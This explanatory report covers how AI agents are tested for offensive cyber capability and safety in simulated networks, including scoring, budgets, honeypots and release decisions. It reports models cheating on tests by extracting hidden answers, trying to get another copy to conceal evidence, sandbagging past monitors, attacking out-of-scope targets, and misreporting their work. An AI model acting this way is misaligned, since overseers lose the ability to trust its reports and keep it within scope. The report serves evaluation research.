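# Testing AI Systems for Capability and Safety in Cyber Ranges

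## What a cyber range is and how an AI agent is tested in one

A cyber range is a controlled network of simulated machines, built to resemble a real network, where people or software can attack and defend without touching live systems. Governments, universities and companies trained people in ranges long before they put AI systems in them. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise hosted by the Ohio Cyber Range Institute at the University of Cincinnati in the summer of 2026, in which the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and private firms simulated attacks and practised defending against them. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, some exercises set a red team, which intrudes, against a blue team, which responds.

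When evaluators test AI in a range, an AI agent takes one of those seats. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model issues a command, receives the output and chooses the next command, often for hundreds of rounds without a person directing it. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, ending when the agent succeeds, fails or exhausts its budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, regularly tests agents this way. The ranges in AISI's *Incident Report* are simulated networks that mimic real systems, and the agent works through them on its own over many steps towards a goal such as finding protected data.

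### Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges

Capture-the-flag tasks are simpler and more common than ranges. An evaluator hides a short string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns that string. Most of these tasks test one skill, such as breaking a flawed cipher or finding the weakness in a web page. A range requires an attack chain, the sequence of steps across several machines that leads from the starting point to the objective. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that real intrusions can take human experts days or weeks and involve dozens of steps. An agent that can perform each step in isolation may still fail to complete the whole chain.

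OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a range scenario in which the agent has to discover for itself that it needs to reverse-engineer a program (work out how it functions from its compiled form). The agent must notice that an internal server is running modified software, find a copy of that software elsewhere on the network, reverse-engineer it, and only then attack the server. A capture-the-flag task on reverse engineering tests the same technical skill, but the evaluator gives the agent the program and asks it to find the weakness.

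Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, makes the same distinction in different terms. In its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, "atomic challenges" have a single objective, while a separate benchmark covers attacks in several stages. Many ranges also use flags, which partly blurs the distinction. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a range with nine flags placed along the attack chain to mark progress.

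AISI started with capture-the-flag tasks and then moved away from them. Ghanem (2025) explained both decisions in a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. AISI often had only a short time with a model before its release, and these tasks are quick to grade because a computer only has to compare two strings. Adapted public challenges also came with a ready-made human baseline, because hundreds of competitors had already tried them. But competitors often publish their solutions, so the answers were in effect online.

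AISI could have fixed that by commissioning private tasks, and it did commission some. Ghanem's larger complaint was about how the tasks were designed. Nearly all of them ran on Linux servers, whereas corporate networks have many Windows machines. The networks were flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other, so a quick scan revealed the whole layout. There were few false trails, and almost never any of the monitoring that a company's security staff would use to catch an intruder. Ghanem granted that evaluators could fix each fault separately, but AISI chose to build from scratch.

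Ghanem found that ready-made ranges for human training tend to steer the trainee towards one weakness, which removes the open-ended searching that AISI wanted to measure. Tools that assemble ranges automatically from standard parts rarely produce a coherent story, in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the architecture of another part of the network. He guesses that good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks. The security company SpecterOps designed and built ranges used in AISI's research, according to a statement of thanks from AISI on the company's product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

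### One run from start to finish

An invented example will make the parts easier to follow. Tarn Freight is a fictional haulage company, and its simulated network has six machines.

| Machine | Part in the exercise | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptop | The agent's starting point | Yes |
| File server | Holds a forgotten password | Yes |
| Print server | Leads nowhere | Yes |
| Build server | Accepts the password; the only route to the database | Yes |
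| Payroll database | Holds the marked record that the agent must retrieve | Yes |
| Partner firm's mail server | Offers a shortcut to the same record | No |

The attack chain has five steps: map the office network, find the password, log in to the build server, gain administrator rights there, and read the record.

Evaluators first build the network. AISI runs its ranges on powerful physical servers, each hosting many virtual machines (complete simulated computers with their own operating systems). It considered the lighter technology common in capture-the-flag tasks, but Ghanem said that non-Linux systems and realistic monitoring would have been hard to add. A good range deliberately includes many machines that are useless to the attacker. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an open set of eight ranges from Fudan University, has 156 machines on its internal networks, and only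 43 of them belong to an attack chain. The other 113, like Tarn Freight's print server, don't help the attacker.

In AISI's ranges, the intruder starts with a foothold inside the network, as the agent does on the staff laptop. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways to get in, and AISI wanted to know what an agent can do afterwards. A score from such a range therefore doesn't cover the first stage of a real attack. Liu and colleagues test that stage separately, with a set of real web applications that the agent must break into from outside.

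The agent then receives a prompt with its objective and its scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task authorizes. In one evaluation described by OpenAI (2026), AISI told the agents in its prompt to act as security experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It gave the agents internet access but no explicit rules on how they could use it. An action can therefore fall outside the scope the evaluators intended without breaking any written rule. The term "unsanctioned action" covers any action outside the intended scope, whether or not the prompt made that scope clear.

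Agents usually get the tools of a penetration tester, someone a company hires to attack its own systems. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same machine to attack from, with common tools from Kali Linux (an operating system made for penetration testing) and short instructions for using them. They limited each task on an internal network to 500 steps and two hours. AISI instead sets its budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and has allowed up to 100 million per range attempt.

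Software records the run as it happens. The logs of Liu and colleagues contain the exchanges with the model, the agent's actions and the reason the run ended, which distinguishes a crashed connection from a failed attack. According to Ghanem, defenders can also use such records to learn what an agent's intrusion looks like on a network. The records also show whether the agent stayed within scope throughout the run, which a final score alone does not show.

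Scoring comes last. Under the strictest rule, only the final objective counts, so an agent in Tarn Freight that logs in to the build server but never gains administrator rights there scores zero. Counting steps gives the same agent three out of five, which distinguishes it from one that never left the laptop. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions. Liu and colleagues check for marker files that the agent must leave on each machine it takes over, including markers in a separate location where only an administrator could write. They reset the environment before the next run so that no agent benefits from an earlier agent's work.

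Whatever the scoring rule, capturing the final flag is weak evidence of how the agent reached it. OpenAI had to repair two of its scenarios because a logging service exposed secrets that created an unplanned shortcut.

The number of attempts matters as much as the scoring rule. According to its system card, OpenAI ran each range scenario 16 times and recorded a pass if at least one attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a scenario one time in ten would therefore pass under OpenAI's rule about 81% of the time. The rule is sensible for finding out whether an attack is possible at all, but poor for judging reliability. Liu and colleagues publish both the average over three attempts and the best-of-three figure, and the gap between them shows how much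 an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next.

### Settings that change what a score means

Two evaluators can run the same agent in the same range and correctly report different results, partly because they may give it different token budgets. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped its shorter, self-contained tasks at 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ranges. It set the lower cap to keep models from different years comparable, but acknowledged that this understates what recent models can do.

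The budget is one part of elicitation, which also includes the prompts, tools and other settings that evaluators use to bring out a system's full ability. AISI once spent two weeks improving the software around a single model without changing the model itself. On the security tasks it used for development, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved version needed only about 13% of the tokens the original had needed to reach a 25% success rate. A low score may therefore reflect a weak agent or a weak set-up, and evaluators can only find out which by working more on the set-up.

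Safeguards are measures developers add to prevent harmful use or harmful actions. They include training a model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs) and account monitoring. As a trusted tester, AISI can have developers switch off their cyber classifiers to test what the model could do if someone got past them. The resulting score reflects the underlying model's capability and overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the product. Refusal training stays in place when the classifiers are off, so an agent may still decline to attack.

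Evaluators then have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose that of ten runs, two succeed, five fail and three end in refusal. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 20%. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that ended in refusal, which would give two out of seven, or 29%. OpenAI says in the biology section of its system card that it counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so as not to underestimate the model. That would give 50%. This last method is the cautious choice for judging danger, but it gives only an upper bound on how often attacks work.

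Internet access changes what a scenario tests. OpenAI designed one scenario around a weakness that became public in 2025 and expected the agent to look it up. Without browsing, the agent can still solve the scenario, but it must find the weakness by probing the service, which is a harder and different skill. AISI has left access on so that agents can download tools as a human attacker would. This weakens containment, the technical limits that keep an agent's actions inside the test environment. The agent's own restraint and the evaluators' monitoring may then be the only things that prevent it from attacking a real website. The internet may also be reachable even when the prompt describes the environment as offline. OpenAI reported that Irregular ran tests in which a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

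Ranges also differ in whether they are defended. AISI's ranges, in the evaluations it published in spring 2026, had no active defence (people or software that detect an intrusion and respond while it is under way), so an agent lost nothing by setting off alarms. One OpenAI scenario temporarily locks the agent out if it triggers too many defensive measures at once. Liu and colleagues go further in some ranges, where a second AI agent plays a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning. Success in an undefended range shows that an agent can find and follow the attack path, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

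Evaluators can use hints to find out which part of a task an agent struggles with. Liu and colleagues use three levels of hints on their internal networks. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the address of its entry point. At the next, it also gets a map of the network, and at the highest, it is told which weaknesses to look for. If an agent fails at Tarn Freight without help but succeeds with the map, it had trouble exploring the network. AISI has also let a human expert suggest things to try during a test, which Ghanem presented as a way to judge how close an agent is to a solution. Success with an expert's help does not measure what the agent can do on its own.

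### Attackers, defenders and three things to measure

In most published range tests, the agent is the attacker. As the defender, it starts with access to Tarn Freight's logs and controls, and must detect the intruder, block the route to the payroll database and keep the company's ordinary services running. Service availability matters for scoring because an agent could stop any attack by disconnecting every machine, but the company would then be unable to operate.

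In either role, a range can help evaluators estimate three quantities. Capability is what a system can achieve when evaluators try to get its best performance by removing safeguards, allowing a generous budget and improving its tools. Propensity is how often a system takes a given kind of action when it is free to choose. To measure it, evaluators need to give the system an opportunity to take the action and run the test many times without asking for it. In the invented network, the partner firm's mail server provides that opportunity. It is a honeypot, a planted and unauthorized target that shows whether an agent leaves its scope. (Security staff use the same word for a trap that alerts them to intruders.) An attack on the print server would not show this, because it is permitted and only wastes time.

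To test how well safeguards work, evaluators give the agent a harmful task with the safeguards on and again with them off, and then try to bypass them. Outside cyber ranges, AISI has posed as an attacker and measured how many hours its experts need to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards. A high score with classifiers disabled doesn't show that the classifiers are weak, because the test didn't include them.

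Evaluators often have to assess more than one of these quantities from the same runs. For example, they can tell from a single Tarn Freight log whether the agent obtained the payroll record and whether it went through the partner's mail server to get it.

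## Why capability and safety results must be read together

An evaluator can report how many runs the agent solved and in how many it left its scope. A reader cannot tell from these totals alone how often the agent solved a run without leaving its scope. To show this, the evaluator has to record and publish both results for each run.

### Four outcomes of a run

Every run has one of four outcomes.

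| | Stayed in scope throughout | Left scope at some point |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached the objective** | Solved in scope (a clean solve) | Solved out of scope |
| **Did not reach it** | Failed in scope | Failed out of scope |

At Tarn Freight, the invented haulage company, an agent that follows the five permitted steps to the payroll record has solved the task in scope. An agent that gets the record through the partner firm's mail server has solved it out of scope, and one that breaks into the mail server but never finds the record has failed out of scope. The partner firm has suffered an intrusion in both out-of-scope cases, so "failed" refers only to the task.

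Suppose that two invented systems, Alder and Birch, each attempt the task 100 times. Each solves 50 runs, and each leaves scope in 20.

| Outcome | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in scope | 30 | 50 |
| Solved out of scope | 20 | 0 |
| Failed in scope | 50 | 30 |
| Failed out of scope | 0 | 20 |
| *Total solved* | *50* | *50* |
| *Total out of scope* | *20* | *20* |

Alder and Birch have identical totals, but Birch has 50 clean solves and Alder has 30. This is because Alder left scope only in runs it solved, while Birch did so only in runs it failed.

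The same reasoning works for any totals. If *S* of *N* runs are solved, *V* leave scope and *X* do both, there are *S* − *X* clean solves. *X* is at most the smaller of *S* and *V*, and at least *S* + *V* − *N* (or zero, if that is negative). For Alder and Birch, *X* could be anything from 0 to 20, so each system could have from 30 to 50 clean solves based on the totals alone. Multiplying the two rates (50% solved, 80% in scope) assumes that leaving scope is unrelated to solving the task, and gives 40 clean solves, which is wrong for both systems.

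The uncertainty shrinks as departures become rare. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, completed 95% of the tasks in one attack benchmark and stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a separate honeypot test. Because the figures come from different tasks, they can't be used to sort runs by both whether the model completed the task and whether it stayed within bounds. If both figures had come from the same runs, the 0.07% departure rate would have left almost no uncertainty about how the runs divided among those four outcomes.

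A developer can also use the four counts to decide what to examine next. Blocking the mail server might eliminate up to 20 of Alder's solves, but it would not reduce Birch's. Birch's results are consistent with an agent that tries forbidden targets when it is stuck, although only the logs could confirm that. Alder's logs would help show whether its out-of-scope solves depended on the mail server, because a run also counts as solved out of scope if the agent probes the server, gives up and then reaches the record by the permitted route.

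The counts do not show which system is safer. Both targeted the partner firm 20 times, and although Birch failed to find the payroll record, it could still have damaged the firm's server during the search.

### Three ways to misread a result

**Inability can look like restraint.** An agent that never attacks the mail server may be respecting its scope, or it may be unable to find or attack the server. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting failed attempts, which still appear in the log, as well as successful break-ins. But an agent that never notices the server makes no attempt, so evaluators also need evidence that the agent could have carried out the forbidden action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a honeypot test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploitation, that used planted targets about as difficult as some of the benchmark's easier problems. A weak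 model's clean record is also no reason to expect the same from a stronger successor.

A capable agent could leave a clean record by concealing what it did. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, raised this possibility after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

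**Refusal looks like inability.** When evaluators count refusals simply as failures, readers can't distinguish them from other runs that failed in scope. The effect on scores can be large. On a biology test in which models find errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. In a cyber range, evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting refusals separately from other in-scope failures.

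Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to identify. When OpenAI prompted Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect it, though this does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. OpenAI also points out that a monitor with access only to a model's actions would struggle to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability.

**An unauthorized shortcut looks like skill.** METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can distort a measurement, though they come from a suite of software tasks rather than a cyber range. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

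METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to improve the result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. An evaluator could score Alder and Birch by the same rules.

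| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | Alder's success rate | Birch's success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | About 71 hours |
| Accept their successes as legitimate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Transformer notes, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both, so the ranking depends on the scoring rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and the middle one has an enormous margin of error. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that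 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Each rule biases the results in some way. Counting cheating as failure penalizes an agent that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Nobody knows what Alder would have done in its 20 out-of-scope runs if the mail server had been closed, so its legitimate success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Birch's could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Discarding the runs removes tasks selectively, and METR found that it left no data for several informative long tasks.

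Breaking into a cyber test's own infrastructure takes security skill, so evaluators should keep such a run as evidence of capability but give it no credit for the assigned task. ExploitGym's scoring does the second of these. It gives credit only if the agent retrieves a flag by running code on the target and an AI judge confirms that the agent used the intended weakness.

A shortcut can make a result misleading even when it breaks no rule. On another benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw to exploit. The model failed, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and exploited that one. OpenAI concluded that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score, and it built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

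### From test results to harm

An agent has to get through several stages before it causes serious damage. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's description of severe harm as requiring a chain of successful steps, with safeguards as barriers along the way. For a single opportunity to cause harm, a simple version of the chain is:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(not stopped)

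When the agent acts on its own initiative, P(attempt) is its propensity and P(success given attempt) reflects its capability. P(not stopped) is the probability that nothing stops an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, and it depends on containment, monitoring and active defence. If an agent attempts an attack in 20% of opportunities, half of its attempts would succeed if nothing stopped them, and the defences miss 10% of those, the probability of harm in any one opportunity is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%.

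No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed any single factor. An agent that attempts an attack in only 1% of opportunities cannot cause harm in more than 1% of them, however skilled it is. This limit holds only under the conditions in which evaluators measured the 1%.

The multiplication also requires both rates to apply under the same conditions. Suppose that half of an agent's possible targets are easy and half are hard. When told to attack, it succeeds against 90% of the easy targets and 10% of the hard ones, an average of 50%. When left to choose, it attacks 20% of all targets. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives an estimate that it will successfully attack 10% of targets.

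| Targets the agent chooses to attack | Calculation | Targets successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of easy targets, 38% of hard ones | ½ × (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1) | 2.8% |
| 38% of easy targets, 2% of hard ones | ½ × (0.38 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1) | 17.2% |

Both rows have the same averages, but the true rate is about six times higher in one than in the other. This is possible because the capability test covered every target, while the agent attacks only the targets it chooses. P(not stopped) raises a similar problem. A skilled attack may be both more likely to succeed and harder to notice, so a monitor's record against clumsy attacks could overstate how well it would stop skilled ones.

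OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra come from three different settings. OpenAI ran its honeypot test with safeguards set to monitor but not intervene. The exploit-development scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reflect the access available through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. The findings on how well Astra can evade monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so.

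Multiplying these results would give a probability of zero, because Astra made no attack in the honeypot test. But OpenAI reports that in a different test, AISI recorded Astra attacking out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. The count fell to 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. An attempt rate therefore depends on the task and instructions as well as the model, so evaluators cannot assume it will hold in another setting.

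In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) is similarly cautious about capability measures. He presents results from several sources side by side but does not combine them into an estimate of how likely incidents are, because their units, tasks and agent software differ. He also argues for evaluating capability together with the security of the test environment, since a benchmark score gives no information about containment.

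### Whether separate tests would be cleaner

One could respond to these problems by testing capability and propensity separately, because the conditions that bring out an agent's best performance are poor for observing its ordinary behaviour. An agent told to capture a flag may treat every reachable machine as a permitted target, and if it then goes out of scope, its behaviour partly reflects the prompt. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence cheating rates, and AISI's comparison suggests the same. OpenAI also cautions that its honeypot figures describe behaviour without cyber safeguards, not normal use.

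A single setting cannot measure both an agent's best performance and its ordinary behaviour, but testing them on unrelated tasks makes the results hard to interpret together. If an agent leaves a forbidden server alone in one test and breaks into different servers in another, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have broken into the one it left alone.

Evaluators can address both problems by running the same tasks in two settings. In one set of Tarn Freight runs, the prompt authorizes and requests an attack on the mail server, and safeguards are off. In the other, the server is out of scope, the agent has its ordinary task, and the safeguards match those in the product. Suppose the agent takes the server in 90 of 100 runs when asked and never touches it when it is out of scope. Inability cannot explain why it left the server alone. If the agent instead failed all 100 times when asked,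 leaving the server alone would be much weaker evidence of restraint.

Pairing also helps with the harm calculation, because evaluators can multiply the attempt and success rates for each target before averaging. This avoids the error in the example of easy and hard targets. Evaluators still have to assume that the agent attacks as competently on its own initiative as it does under instruction, and they can check this only if the ordinary setting produces enough attempts.

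OpenAI tested agents on office work in email, sales records and similar applications. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorized transactions or data leaks, fell from 18.8% without the policy to 8.0% with it. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Testing only with the policy would not have shown how heavily Sol's behaviour depended on it.

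Testers who see only the finished product can miss weaknesses in the underlying model, as a biology evaluation shows. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the non-profit research organization SecureBio, covers variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. With full production safeguards, the model always refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. An early variant rarely refused when the separate classifiers were off, so the production result had depended on the classifiers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

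Paired testing requires more runs. If evaluators change the prompt and the safeguards together, they cannot tell which change caused a difference in the results. To separate the two effects, they need four sets of runs, one for each combination of prompt and safeguards. Pairing also does not remove evaluation awareness, since an agent may suspect it is being tested in every setting and behave accordingly.

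### How OpenAI weighed both results before release

OpenAI's decisions on three versions of Astra in the autumn of 2026 show developers using capability and safety results together. OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
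- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical. It based the decision on benchmarks and on expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found unknown flaws in both targets and turned them into working attacks.

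The designation required OpenAI to strengthen safeguards during development and reduce the risk of severe harm from both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself, but it did not rule out a release. When a malicious user makes the attempt in the harm formula, refusals and classifiers are meant to block it. If the model acts without authorization, there may be no harmful request to refuse, so safety depends on monitoring, containment and the model's own restraint.

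OpenAI therefore set safeguards against both misuse and unauthorized actions. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably and initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get around refusal training), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To limit unauthorized actions, OpenAI required a high standard of alignment and added monitoring that can stop a running task. It also paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

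OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to its system card, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, but the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors inspect had become less revealing. This weakened one means of catching attempts to break restrictions, even though such attempts seemed to have become less frequent. OpenAI described the model's own alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The release therefore depends heavily on the quality of the evidence that Astra respects restrictions, most of which OpenAI produced itself.

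Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to launch in October, but OpenAI shelved the release in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization or on how it reported its work.

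Jain also said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up early has many in-scope failures. Training it to persist turns some of those failures into clean solves, but it may lead the agent to leave its scope in others. A higher completion rate alone therefore does not show how much of the gain is legitimate. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no counts of these outcomes, so outsiders cannot calculate the legitimate share for that model.

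GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the gap of nearly two months as time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, this time without internet access. OpenAI again rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how far OpenAI had corrected the shelved model's faults.

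thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the challenge grows with each model. The harm formula supports this where capability has increased: if an agent attempts attacks as often as before but succeeds more often, the risk rises unless the defences improve. How much cyber capability increased is less clear. By thezvi's account, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The model also showed more evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which makes its steady alignment scores harder to trust.

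The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a policy of judging protections together. Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, OpenAI reviews whether the model's protections are sufficient for its capabilities and access. During training, when OpenAI knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it also planned to limit the configuration with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

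## Experiments that measure attack capability

In 2026, AISI published results from three attack ranges of increasing difficulty: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Until April, no model had solved even the first. By December, two models had solved the third in every run that went to completion.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its attack chain has 32 steps, from reconnaissance (finding out which machines and services are there) to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the full chain would take a person 20 hours. As in AISI's other early ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses in sequence, so the evaluators know that a complete route exists and can record how far each run gets.

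In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the chain.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally able, the later one would still get six or more of the nine total successes about 18% of the time.

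The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ by one run. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 completions in 10 attempts, which made GPT-5.5 the second model to finish the range. The later article on Mythos gives 3 in 10. The reason for the change is unclear, though AISI may have run the model again or rescored one of the original attempts. Either way, the difference matters little for estimating GPT-5.5's capability, because an agent that finishes a quarter of its runs on average would score exactly 2 out of 10 about 28% of the time and exactly 3 about 25% of the time.

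Success on short tasks did not guarantee success on the range. Digital Watch reports average pass rates on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Yet as of AISI's April report, GPT-5.4 had not completed The Last Ones in any of its ten runs.

### Counting completions and counting steps

Counting only completed chains is appropriate for testing whether an agent can take over the network, but it is a poor guide to how close an unsuccessful agent came and can make progress look sudden.

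To see why, suppose an agent gets through each step with probability *q*, and the first failure ends the run. It completes all 32 steps with probability *q*^32, and the average number of steps it completes is *q*(1 − *q*^32)/(1 − *q*).

| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 96% | 27% | 17.5 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
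| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

An agent whose success rate on each step rises from 96% to 99% completes the whole chain more than two and a half times as often. The average number of steps completed rises less steeply. It also shows improvement among agents that rarely or never finish, so evaluators can use it to see when a model is getting close to finishing.

Real runs are more complicated, because agents can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. In AISI's results for Mythos Preview, the hard steps seem to have come late. The three completed runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. If every step were equally hard, an agent with a 30% completion rate would average only about 12 steps in its failed runs. Seven runs are too few to locate the hard steps confidently, but an evaluator could look for them in the logs.

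Much of the gap between Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6's 16 comes from the three runs that Mythos finished. The averages alone could therefore give the false impression that Mythos got about six steps further in every run. The two models are still not equal, since leaving out any model's best runs would lower its average.

Step counts also depend on how the designers divide the chain. At Tarn Freight, mapping the office network is one of five steps. If the evaluators split it into four smaller steps, an agent that mapped the network and then got stuck would score four out of eight instead of one out of five for the same work. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing agents on one range, but much less useful for comparing results from different ranges.

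### How scores change with the token budget

AISI plots the average number of steps each model completed on The Last Ones against total tokens used, with a shaded band from the model's worst run to its best. Models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced a better score.

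The chart is less reliable beyond 10 million tokens for some models. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with the full budget. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages come from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so a bend in one of those lines at that point could reflect the change in sample as well as the effect of more tokens.

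Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, stopped at 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview's final score reflects ten times as many tokens as well as any improvement in the model, so a fair comparison uses each model's score at the same token count. Even then, the ranking at 10 million tokens may not hold at 100 million, because one agent may find the easy steps quickly and then stall while another keeps making progress.

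### Cooling Tower

The Cooling Tower range represents an organization with an industrial control system, which is a form of operational technology (computers that run physical equipment). An attacker also has to get through conventional IT systems like those in an ordinary office.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. The model therefore barely had a chance to use that skill, which the final result alone would not have shown.

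According to the article on its results, the later checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This supports the view that it was stronger than the April version, a question the results on The Last Ones had left open. It also shows that the model could carry an attack through both parts of the range in a single run, but not which part was harder. Evaluators could test that by starting some agents at the industrial systems and measuring how often they finish from there.

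### Zero Energy

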